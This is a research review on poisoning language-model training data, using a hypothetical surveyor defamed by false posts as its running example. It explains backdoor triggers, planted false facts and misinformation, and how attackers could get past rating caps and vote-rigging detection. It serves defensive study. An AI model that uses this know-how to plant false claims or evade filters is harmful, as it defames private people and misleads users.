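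Mixing in some clean examples even helped the attack. Without any, a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, needed about 50,000 poisoned examples before it answered only Michael in German. Clean examples probably help the model learn when not to apply the new behaviour. If that also holds for facts, ordinary text about other surveyors could help a model link an accusation to Orrel alone.

### Count, rate and what else the data says

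It makes sense that the number of false documents matters if most clean text is unrelated to the planted association. Unrelated examples then do little to cancel the poisoned ones, as Hillel and colleagues suggested for ratings. Adding articles about football, for example, gives the model no evidence that Orrel is honest.

The rate matters for a different outcome, the general quality of the model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share of the pretraining tokens, ε, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

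Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Halder and colleagues proved that a would normally be 2 if the damage varied smoothly with the poisoning rate. Their measured values were not whole numbers, and they suggest this is because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. Whatever the value of a, a fixed number of bad documents does less general damage as the training set grows, so a developer's overall quality scores become less likely to reveal a small campaign, even if the campaign still works.

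A third quantity is the share of the text about Orrel that is false. With a dozen accurate pages and 100 false posts about her, that share would be about 89%. Adding a trillion tokens about other subjects would change neither the number of false posts nor this share, but publishing 100 more accurate pages about her would lower the share to about 47%. We can't learn how much those pages would help from experiments that vary only the total amount of clean data.

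### False beliefs planted in pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had already planted both false beliefs and backdoors and checked what remained after later training. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, then applied instruction tuning and DPO using clean data.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, three of the four attacks survived both kinds of tuning. The models still wrote gibberish or repeated confidential prompts when given a trigger, and they favoured planted claims without one. The fourth attack, which was meant to make the models obey harmful requests, failed.

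The researchers tested false beliefs only at a rate of 0.1%, which was enough to plant them. They tried lower rates only for gibberish. That attack was about as strong at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still survived at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens, but it had no clear effect at 0.0001%. People sometimes cite the 0.001% figure for poisoning in general, though it comes only from the gibberish attack.

The planted beliefs were 50 product recommendations and 50 factual errors, all comparisons between two things. The errors included claims that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar, that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, and that Yahoo handles more daily searches than Google. For each comparison, the team generated 50 questions with answers and used 40 to poison the model and 10 to test it. In the forced-choice test, poisoned models chose the attacker's side more often than clean models did, for both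 facts and products.

This is direct evidence that false statements in pretraining data can affect a finished chatbot. But the poisoning rate of 0.1% meant 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. If those tokens were split equally among 100 comparisons, each would get a million. There were only 40 short training exchanges for each comparison, so the models probably saw every exchange hundreds of times.

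In one sample answer, the tuned 7-billion-parameter model was asked whether Texas is larger than California. It replied that Texas is slightly smaller and made up areas for both states. The question has the same form as "Does Tamsin Orrel have a fraud conviction?", but we can't tell from a single chosen example how often the model answered this way.

### Medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues (2025) used a less artificial kind of falsehood, replacing part of The Pile, a public training dataset, with medical misinformation written by an AI model. In the first tests, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of three topics. According to TechSpot, the resulting models gave more harmful answers on those topics and on medical subjects that the misinformation hadn't covered.

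The researchers then looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that still had an effect. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot adds that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level. The misinformation may not have caused all of those errors, because a model trained without it also gets some medical questions wrong.

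The most popular open benchmarks for medical models did not detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution. A benchmark made up of questions about diagnoses and drug doses is unlikely to reveal a false claim about vaccines and cannot reveal one about a surveyor.

The 2,000 articles may be a better guide to Orrel's case than 250 documents of gibberish, because they contained false claims in ordinary prose. But they covered a whole subject, and the test measured harmful medical content in general. A model could produce more of that content without learning any one of the planted claims.

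The estimate for a larger training set also depends heavily on whether the number of false articles matters or their share of the training data. If the share matters, 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token training set would be 100 million tokens, or 200,000 articles of the same length. If the number matters, 2,000 articles would still be enough. A result from one size of training set doesn't show which matters.

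### Facts that flip suddenly

Developers often update a model by pretraining it further on newer text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested whether this could replace facts a model has already learned. They further pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 general-knowledge facts, written in styles such as news, forum posts and encyclopedias. Some statements were false, for example that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck.

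The training text contained nothing except statements of these facts. A "poison ratio" of 50% therefore means one false statement for every true one, and can't be compared with a poisoning rate of 50% in ordinary training data. The shares of answers that gave the false version were as follows:

| False share of the statements | Answers giving the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
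| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and about 64% at most |

The paper's abstract gives a figure above 55% for ratios of 50% and higher, but in the detailed results the figure exceeds 55% only at ratios of 90% and higher. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the models still mostly avoided the false answer, presumably because they had learned the true one in their original pretraining.

The share of facts on which a model preferred the false version tended to stay level for long stretches of training and then rise quickly. When all the statements were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps of four texts each, or about 77 texts per fact. A developer who gets correct answers from a model halfway through an update therefore can't assume that the second half will be harmless.

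Some of this abruptness may come from the scoring. The internal test records only which of two answers the model assigns the higher probability, so a steadily drifting preference would look like a sudden change when it crosses the midpoint. The strength of the preference did change gradually with the poison ratio. At 10% false statements, the first word of the true answer was still roughly 20 to 55 times as likely as that of the false one, on average. At 50%, the false word was about 4 times as likely as the true one, at 90% about 90 times, and at 100% about 1,500 times. But these figures compare different training runs, so they don't rule out real jumps within a run.

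*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a more gradual effect from training Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts. The paper's measure, the belief rate, rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500. If planting a fact always required a threshold number of documents, we would expect little effect below that number and a large one above it.

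Orrel's situation resembles the case in which all the statements were false, since the few pages about her probably contain nothing about convictions. But Churina and colleagues also found that concrete, widely known facts shifted more than specialised facts and dates, so obscurity doesn't always make a fact easier to change.

The narrow training also damaged the models. Early in training, a model could give a coherent false reason for its new answer. Later it kept the answer, but its explanations became repetitive and fragmented. Scores on a common-sense test fell sharply. Some of the wrong answers may therefore have come from general damage that a developer would notice. The false answers carried over only partly to Russian, where the models became more likely to give an unclear answer than the false one. The researchers did not instruction-tune the models afterwards, so it's unknown whether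 the false answers would have survived in a chatbot.

### The results side by side

These experiments differ in almost everything that could affect how much poisoned data is needed. Each amount below had a measurable effect, but only some of the studies looked for the minimum.

| Study | What the poison taught | Amount | Size of model or data | When the poison entered | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
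| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents; 100 failed | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Pretraining | Free writing, before any tuning |
| Souly and colleagues | German after a trigger | 50 to 90 examples, at one learning rate | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instruction tuning | Free answers |
| *Homeopathic Learning* | German for a named person | 500 examples among 100,000 clean ones; 400 failed | 8 billion parameters | Instruction tuning | Free answers |
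| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.001% of tokens | 604 million to 7 billion parameters | Pretraining | Free answers, after tuning |
| Zhang and colleagues | False comparisons | 0.1% of tokens, the only rate tested | 604 million to 7 billion parameters | Pretraining | Forced choice, after tuning |
| Alber and colleagues | Medical misinformation | 2,000 articles, or 0.001% of tokens | 100 billion training tokens | Pretraining | Share of harmful content |
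| Churina and colleagues | False versions of known facts | Half of all statements about the facts | 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters | Further pretraining | Short answers, before any tuning |

No row covers the case Orrel's clients would face, which combines a claim about a private person, an open-ended question and a model that has been through later tuning.

### Why 250 is not the number for Orrel

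A backdoor is easier to learn in several ways than a false accusation against Orrel. Its trigger is a fixed phrase that hardly ever occurs elsewhere, and the evaluators put that exact phrase in the prompt. Clients will ask about Orrel in many ways, sometimes misspelling her name or mentioning only her firm, and the model has to connect all these questions with the same accusation.

Gibberish is also very easy to teach. Any string of random characters counts as success, so the model doesn't need to retain anything from a particular document. To defame Orrel, it has to produce the right crime with the right name instead of anything else it might write about a surveyor. Anthropic, which took part in the research by Souly and colleagues, claims the near-constant count only for simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

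Even within one experiment, results vary with what the attacker wants the model to write. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested instruction-tuned models with poisoned data meant to make them insert names, years and other kinds of content. With 1% of the data poisoned, success fell steadily as the desired answers got longer, and fell most steeply for names. From only 10 examples containing seven different years, the models learned to insert years in general and produced 39 different ones on average. With names, they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen. That would be enough for Orrel's enemy, who needs only one name, but an accusation deep in a long biography may be harder to plant than one in a short reply.

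Documents also differ in length. A poisoned document in the main backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment under a news article might have 50. If the effect depends on the total number of tokens, 250 of those documents correspond to 8,400 comments. Souly and colleagues suspect that it depends instead on the number of separate adjustments, in which case 250 short comments might do nearly as much as 250 long documents.

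Later training is another obstacle. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining. In a separate test, they took GPT-3.5 Turbo models with the German backdoor and tuned them on German questions answered in English. A hundred such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. But those examples targeted the unwanted behaviour, and a developer who has never heard of Orrel won't write examples of a chatbot declining to call her a criminal.

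The number for Orrel could therefore be much higher than 250. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents for the effect of implanting a fact to emerge, and more for less plausible facts. But neither 250 nor 10,000 is a safe limit for her, because the number could also be lower than 250. Fraud is a short and plausible accusation, and few pages about Orrel would compete with it.

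### Are larger models easier to poison?

Needing a near-constant number of false documents favours the attacker as models grow, because larger training sets draw on more places where the attacker can post. The evidence conflicts on whether the effect survives instruction tuning in a large model.

In Graf and colleagues' experiments, tuning left about 40% of a planted company preference in the 65-million-parameter model, but less than 15% in the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for triggered behaviour, which survived later training on clean data better as models grew from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. In most of their comparisons, plain statements of the planted association worked better than sample dialogues.

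Both results could be right. Clean tuning data almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on it should do little to change how the model responds to the trigger. A larger model may be better at retaining such a rare association. The same data contains many balanced answers to ordinary questions, which could weaken a general preference for Boeing over Airbus. A larger model may also be better at generalizing from those answers to companies the tuning data never mentions.

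Orrel's name is as rare as a trigger, and tuning examples are unlikely to include it. But developers train chatbots to be careful with accusations against private people, and a capable model might apply that caution to her. It could then retain the claim that she was convicted but usually decline to state it, which would protect her only until someone asked a question that got around this caution.

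The evidence on the format of the poison also conflicts. Plain statements worked well as backdoors, but the preference that unlabelled text planted in Graf and colleagues' largest model disappeared after tuning. False posts about Orrel would mostly be plain statements, so this conflict matters more for her than for an attacker who can write whole dialogues.

Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the attack that made them repeat confidential prompts, but found no clear relation to size for their other attacks, including the false comparisons. All of these pretraining experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters. A trend from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, or from 65 million to 1.3 billion, is weak evidence about a commercial model that is far larger and much more heavily tuned.

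## What makes a claim about a person stick

Whether a model repeats an accusation against Orrel depends on how many false posts reach the training data, how they are worded, how far apart they appear in training, and what other text about her is in the data. A model may finish the sentence "In 2019 a court convicted Tamsin Orrel of" exactly as a post does, yet leave the accusation out of its answer when a client asks whether she is trustworthy. Memorizing the post is enough to finish the sentence, but to use the accusation in its answer to the client, the model must have learned it as a claim it can restate in other words.

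### Memorizing a sentence and knowing a fact

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested whether models could answer questions about people they had only read about in biographies. The researchers invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained small models from scratch on short biographies of all these people, tuned the models to answer questions about half of them, and then asked about the other half.

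With one biography per person, the models could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the new questions correctly. Varying the text improved their accuracy, but larger models and as many as 1,350 passes over the biographies did not.

| Text about each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
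| One biography, with its sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's details from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When there was one biography per person, the classifier could hardly ever identify the employer until the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding details rather than to the person. With varied biographies, the classifier could identify nearly all the details as soon as the model had read the name. Clients usually supply little except a name, so answering their questions depends on a link between the name and the details.

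So a campaign that posts one comment a thousand times may teach the model the comment's wording but not the accusation. But this isn't something to rely on, because even with a single biography, the models got 33% of birth dates right. They could do this because the birth date always came straight after the name, and an accusation against Orrel would often be close to her name too.

The models also did much better when pretraining included questions and answers about half of the people, answering 86.6% of questions about the other half from one biography each. Adding varied biographies of some people, called "celebrities" in the paper, improved answers about people with only one biography. The web has many questions with answers and a lot of varied text about celebrities, so a commercial model can probably learn a fact from less varied text than one would expect from the 9.7% result.

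A later paper, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), uses similar biographies and also treats varied wording as crucial for knowledge. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) is more useful because it tested invented biographies in ordinary pretraining. It trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on web text, with each biography inserted up to 256 times.

With 16 copies of a biography in its training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt contained the biography up to that point. It was much less accurate when the prompt contained only the person's name. With many repetitions, a model trained on paraphrases did better from the name alone than one trained on exact copies.

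Some attributes were easier to recover than others, even from the same biography. Occupations and email addresses, for example, differed from other attributes in how easy they were to recover. None of the attributes was a criminal conviction, so we don't know how easy an accusation would be to recover.

Wei and colleagues also inserted conversations that implied something about each speaker. Given a username, the models picked the right description from ten only slightly more often than chance. Given a description, the larger model picked the right username 34% of the time after 64 copies. A model might therefore connect "a surveyor with a fraud conviction" to Orrel without connecting Orrel to fraud.

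### Repetition and forgetting

Language models are bad at recalling facts that their training data rarely mentions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

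People who could see the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. The researchers also retrained a smaller model after removing the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents, which is good evidence that the documents caused the correct answers.

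For rare pairs, the number of documents that mentioned only the subject didn't predict accuracy. By the same logic, the pages about Orrel's surveying practice wouldn't help a model learn the accusation. The attacker needs documents that mention both her and the fraud, and even ten of those might well have no effect.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, watched this learning happen. They inserted passages about invented subjects while continuing the pretraining of OLMo, an open model. Each passage immediately made its facts more probable, and then the gain faded as the model trained on other text. If R is the share of the gain that remains, then between training steps t₁ and t₂ after the last passage,

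R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a × log(t₂ ÷ t₁)

where a measures the speed of forgetting. The model loses as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so forgetting is fast at first and then slows down. Ten exact copies produced a larger gain than ten paraphrases, but it faded faster. By step 2,000 the two were about equal.

Chang and colleagues propose a "learnability threshold". If the gaps between mentions of a fact are too long, each gain disappears before the next mention, and the model never learns the fact, however long training continues. They estimated the threshold by extending their forgetting curves and didn't observe it directly. If they are right, a model would learn almost nothing from a few posts about Orrel scattered through trillions of tokens.

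Newer experiments also show that timing matters. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of pretraining, the final 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized them. When they inserted the same texts only during the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the texts were spread throughout. An attacker can't choose when a developer's program will reach a web page, but an accusation that enters late, through chats or ratings, is followed by less training that could weaken it.

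The 8-billion-parameter model also memorized less at each level of repetition when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. This is hard to reconcile with the near-constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. One possible but untested explanation is that other text rarely disturbs what a model has learned about a rare trigger, whereas a biography is made of common names, cities and jobs, which appear in other combinations throughout the rest of the data. Biographies are still a better guide than backdoors to an accusation against a person, so larger training sets probably give Orrel some protection. Larger models reduce that protection, because they memorized texts after fewer repetitions.

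A model can be trained on a whole book and memorize little of it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports tests of Llama 3.1 models on books from their training data. The 70-billion-parameter model had memorized passages of *The Da Vinci Code*, but the tests found effectively no memorization of another novel, *Killer Instinct*. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that memorization increases more than proportionally with the number of copies of a text, and that models seldom memorize text with few duplicates.

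### How firmly a model can hold a false fact

A model that repeats a falsehood might drop it at the first objection, or never use it for anything except answering a direct question. Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of test to measure how deeply a model had absorbed a false fact:

- **Generality:** Does the model use the fact in related tasks, such as writing code or estimating a quantity that depends on it?
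- **Robustness:** Does it keep to the fact after a warning that its training contained something false, or during a four-turn debate with another model?
- **Internal representation:** Does the model's internal activity for the false statement resemble its activity for true ones?

They planted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The easiest to plant were events after the end of the model's training data. False versions of earlier events were second, such as a claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the breakaway league LIV Golf in 2022, when in fact he joined. Plausible technical falsehoods were third, and blatant falsehoods, such as a different law of gravity, were the hardest.

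The facts generally passed the first two kinds of test, except for some of the blatant falsehoods. Asking a model to reason for longer made almost no difference, and models that began reasoning with one version of a fact switched to the other in at most about 10% of cases. The documents were in English, but the models gave the false answers just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Larger models learned the facts at least as well as smaller ones.

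The third kind of test gave more mixed results. Ordinary classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones mostly labelled the planted facts as true. Stricter classifiers, trained to find planted falsehoods, still picked out most of them, but missed all the planted events set after the training data ended and three of the five false claims about earlier events. These two groups are the most plausible of the planted facts and the closest to an accusation against a person.

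The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false statement before training. It accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most of the tests. A plausible accusation such as fraud is probably among the easier ones to plant.

Slocum and colleagues also tested what made the documents effective. It mattered most that the documents agreed with each other and stated the fact clearly and directly. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests, but citing famous people and institutions made no difference compared with citing invented sources or none. If this holds for ordinary training, an anonymous post about Orrel could have as much effect as one that cites a court.

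Variety had a narrower effect here than in the 2023 biographies. Replacing paraphrases of one text with many kinds of document barely changed the model's answers to direct questions, but made it use the fact much more in indirect tasks. The two results are compatible because even the least varied documents here were paraphrases, and Llama had already learned how to answer questions. Paraphrases might be enough to affect a model's answer to "Does Orrel have a fraud conviction?", but affecting its answer to "Should I hire her?" would probably take more varied text.

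The 2,000 to 10,000 documents usually needed for an effect are a poor estimate of how many pretraining would require. Documents about the planted fact made up half of the training text in these experiments, so the model was trained on them constantly and had little time to forget the fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports a side effect of such concentrated training. Models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, even invented places as famous as Hogwarts. Some of what looks like firm belief in the planted fact may therefore come from a weaker general ability to tell what is real.

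### Labelling a claim as false

Slocum and colleagues found that putting a disclaimer at the top of every document did little to stop a model from absorbing a false claim, unless the claim was blatantly false. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger warnings in *Negation Neglect*. One of their six false claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. They surrounded documents about each claim with several sentences saying that the story was fabricated, then trained Qwen3.5-397B on the resulting text. The belief rate is the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

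| What the model received | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents about the claim | 2.5% |
| Training on documents that present the claim as true | 92.4% |
| Training on the same documents with warnings that the claim is false | 88.6% |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Training on documents that deny the claim within the sentence | 0% and 7%, for the two claims tested |
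| The documents with warnings in the prompt, without training on them | 15.3% |

The warnings made almost no difference in training, even though the model mostly interpreted them correctly when the same documents were in its prompt. Labeling a claim as fiction, or as having a 3% probability of being true, didn't work either. After a smaller Qwen model trained on documents with these labels, its belief rate rose from 12% to more than 97%.

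Adding the true version, for example that Noah Lyles won the race, brought the average down to 39.9%. Putting the denial inside the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", was more effective.

The 7% result is the closest to Orrel's case because it concerned an unknown person. The researchers invented a man called Brennan Holloway and trained a model on documents saying that he was not a dentist. The model denied that he was a dentist in open-ended answers, but still sometimes wrote "dentist" when it had to fill in a blank after his name. It had learned both the denial and an association between the name and the job. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict words about dentistry, the belief rate fell to 1.6%. "Tamsin Orrel has no conviction for fraud" could likewise teach a model to associate her with fraud, because it puts her name next to the crime.

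Mayne and colleagues also found that a model could learn the documents without coming to believe the claim, as long as they trained it on answers that denied the claim as well. When they removed those answers and continued training on the documents, the model quickly came to believe the claim again. They conclude that training is biased towards solutions in which the claim is true, but they don't know where the bias comes from.

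Many articles debunk a rumour by telling the story in full and then saying that it is false, much like the documents with warnings. If a newspaper did this for Orrel, a model might learn the accusation from the article meant to clear her. A report could instead deny the accusation in the same sentence that mentions it and state what really happened. If a court had convicted one of Orrel's clients, the report could name that client, which would be like naming the real winner of the race. But a wholly invented accusation has no such true version to report.

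That is still an inference from fine-tuning models on many documents about one claim. In ordinary pretraining, a debunking article is one document among billions. Models also do learn that Sherlock Holmes is fictional, presumably because so much other text treats him as a character. The risk also looks smaller for chatbots that find the article by live search, because the warning is then in the prompt.

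*Epistemic Goggles* (2026) describes a possible remedy that developers could apply. The method edits the changes that training makes to a model's weights, so that the model learns a document's contents as false. It largely overcame Negation Neglect where written warnings failed, and the effect lasted through further training that pushed the model back towards the claim. The developer would still need to know which documents to treat as false.

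### When true and false statements compete

If a model reads a true and a false answer equally often, it might be expected to settle on the true one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with mathematics problems that each appeared once with the correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was

share of the truth = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + total P of all the possible false answers)

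A model that matched the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors varied at random from problem to problem, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. When the same false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, it scored 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall to the false answers being slightly shorter. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth in either case.

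The correct answer did beat a different consistent error, scoring 55.6%, so consistency doesn't always protect a falsehood. The experiments also failed to confirm Krestnikov's original explanation, that models favour whatever is easier to compress. But they suggest that training gives models no general tendency towards the truth. If ten posts accused Orrel of ten different crimes, the accusations would partly compete with one another, whereas ten matching accusations would not. This fits the importance of consistency in Slocum and colleagues' results, though extending the findings from arithmetic to accusations is a large step.

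A model may also pick up clues about whether a claim is true from the rest of the document. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that two event descriptions from the same news article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model could reduce its prediction errors by learning that a page with one falsehood is more likely to contain others. Learning this would not help much with a post that gets Orrel's town and profession right and is wrong only about the conviction.

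Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied what happens inside a model that has learned two conflicting versions of a claim about a person. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, they further trained four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had two biographies that differed in one detail, such as the university. Versions of GPT-2 XL trained with and without the contradictions became more certain of their internal predictions at the same pace until about layer 40 of 48. After that, the version trained on contradictions became less certain, while the other continued to become more certain. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

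A model in this state may well give different answers to differently worded questions, so one test question about Orrel could miss the accusation. Pham and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models trained on conflicting texts tended to favour the texts that were formal and had few spelling mistakes. Polished writing may therefore help a claim stick even if naming a respected institution doesn't.

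### Are obscure people easier targets?

The usual argument is that a celebrity has thousands of accurate pages to outweigh a false claim, while Orrel has a dozen. Some measurements support this. Slocum and colleagues found it easiest to plant facts on which the model had no competing knowledge. In *Layer of Truth*, models mostly avoided false answers about well-known facts unless false statements outnumbered true ones.

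Models can still learn false claims about famous people. After enough concentrated training, the model learned the planted claim about Dustin Johnson even though news reports about his move to LIV Golf directly contradicted it. In ordinary pretraining, an attacker would probably need about as many false documents as there are accurate ones, which could mean thousands for a famous golfer.

The amount of competing text also depends on the claim. Few pages about Johnson say that he has no fraud conviction, so little text would directly contradict an invented one. But thousands of pages follow his name with words about golf, and each one trains the model to expect something other than a crime. Orrel has very little of this indirect protection. None of these studies compared the same accusation against a famous and an unknown person, so the size of the difference is unknown.

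The evidence on rare facts suggests that a model may never learn a claim about an obscure person, even when little other text competes with it. BLOOM was only 25% accurate on true facts with about ten relevant documents, and the models in *Hubble* forgot biographies that appeared only early in training. A celebrity's name comes up constantly, but a model might train on billions of tokens between two mentions of Orrel. It will most likely learn nothing lasting from a handful of posts about her.

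A model may also decline to answer questions about someone it doesn't recognize. The nearest measurement is from Slocum and colleagues, who asked Llama open-ended questions about events after the end of its training data. The original model declined to answer about 50% of the time, but after training on the false documents it declined only about 20% of the time. It is an inference that the same would happen with unknown people. If it does, this protection would be weakest after a large campaign, when Orrel would need it most.

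The evidence suggests that a target's obscurity helps a persistent attacker more than a casual one. A few posts about Orrel would probably have no lasting effect, but hundreds of varied, consistent documents would compete with almost no other text. The same campaign against a celebrity would have to compete with far more text, though the model could already identify the person.

A model may also confuse people who share a name. Suppose one Daniel Hale is a dentist and another is a builder with a real conviction for fraud. Accurate reports about the builder could lead a model to accuse the dentist, even if the training data contained no false statements. Allen-Zhu and Li gave all their people unique names, so their results don't cover this case. The conflicting biographies in *Where Knowledge Collides* are the closest test, and they suggest that a model asked about "Daniel Hale" may sometimes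 describe one man and sometimes the other.

Extra details in the question should help the model tell the two men apart. The models in *Hubble* recalled facts much better when the prompt contained more of a person's biography, so a client who asks about "Daniel Hale, the dentist in Leeds" is probably less likely to get the builder's record. Clients who type only the name will probably get information about whichever man has more written about him. A campaign against the builder could harm the dentist in the same way, even if the attacker has never heard of him.

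## Filtering ratings and logs before training

Hundreds of varied, consistent examples are more likely than a handful to teach a model an accusation against Orrel, so a developer who removes most of them before training may protect her even if a few remain. Ratings and chat logs are easier to filter than web pages because the developer knows which account each one came from.

Suppose 200 of a developer's 10,000 ratings are thumbs-ups for answers that say Orrel has a fraud conviction. That is enough to worry about, because in *LLM Hypnosis*, 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 clean ones made a small model choose false financial news 73% of the time in a forced-choice test.

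### Limits on each account

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings from each account are used in training. Suppose the limit is five and also removes a tenth of the 9,800 honest ratings, because some honest users rate a lot of answers.

| Source of the 200 hostile ratings | Hostile share with no cap | Hostile share with a cap of five |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 5 of 8,825 (0.06%) |
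| 200 accounts | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 200 of 9,020 (2.2%) |

Capping the number of ratings per account nearly eliminates an attack from one account. When the attack is spread across 200 accounts, the cap removes no hostile ratings but does remove some honest ones, which slightly raises the hostile share. An attacker who knew the limit would need only 40 accounts to get the same number of hostile ratings through.

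The closest measured case is Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers is better. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives the cost of rigging such a vote as

cost = (N ÷ m, rounded up) × cost of an account + N × cost of an action + set-up cost

Here N is the number of actions the attacker needs and m is the number each account can take. Lowering m forces the attacker to get more accounts, but it also discards more honest ratings. The paper suggests setting m at, for example, the median number of actions per honest user, which could restrict almost half of those users.

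Limiting how many messages an account can send also helps, because an attacker has to request more answers than they rate. In the paper's simulations, raising the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes but 206,000 attempts, because the model seldom came up. Hillel and colleagues got GPT-5 to make a false statement in 43% of its answers. At that rate, an attacker would need about 465 answers to upvote the false statement 200 times.

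Gmail users can mark messages as "not spam", and attackers have tried to mislead Google's spam filter by reporting huge amounts of spam this way. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't report how far any of them succeeded. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences, recommends capping each user's contribution or giving less weight to each further report from the same user. If each report counted half as much as the one before, 200 from one account would add up to less than two full reports, but honest users who report often would also lose most of their influence.

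A cap on ratings per account works only if the developer can tell which ratings came from the same account. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID before using them to improve its models, which protects users' privacy. A developer that does this has to apply the cap before removing the IDs, or replace each ID with a random label that still groups one person's chats together.

### Many accounts

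Accounts are not hard to get. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen wrote in *The War Against Spam* (2007) that spammers were using programs to create thousands of Google accounts, even though opening one required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The spammers passed the puzzles to people, who solved them for pay or without knowing what they were for. Bursztein adds that limits on accounts have fed a black market in fake and stolen ones.

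So the developer also has to find accounts that work together. The leaderboard paper tested a way of spotting hostile voters by how unusual their votes are:

T = −2 × Σ log P(vote | honest user)

A high T means an honest user would be unlikely to vote this way. The program simulates many honest voters and flags a real voter if fewer than 1% of the simulated ones have a T at least as high. In the tests, this caught attackers who voted at random whenever their favoured model wasn't in the comparison, but attackers who followed the public rankings in those comparisons easily avoided detection.

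The website could catch these attackers by publishing slightly altered rankings and looking for voters who follow the alterations. But the larger the alterations, the less useful the rankings are to other users. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that when attackers cast about 20% of their votes normally, detection accuracy fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect on the ranking.

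At the 1% threshold, the test also flags about one honest user in a hundred by design. A service with a million honest raters would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them, and more if their tastes vary more than the simulation assumes.

The method would be harder to use for Orrel. Everyone on Chatbot Arena votes on the same set of models, so there is a normal pattern to compare against. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot about Orrel, so 200 accusations could make up most of the developer's data on Orrel. The developer would have to rely on other clues, such as accounts opened in the same week, or otherwise unrelated accounts interested in the same surveyor. Shared internet addresses are another clue, but students at one university may share them too.

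Not all campaigns use fake accounts. Bursztein describes how users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app in 2017. If 200 real people each submit one rating against Orrel, tests for fake accounts won't catch them.

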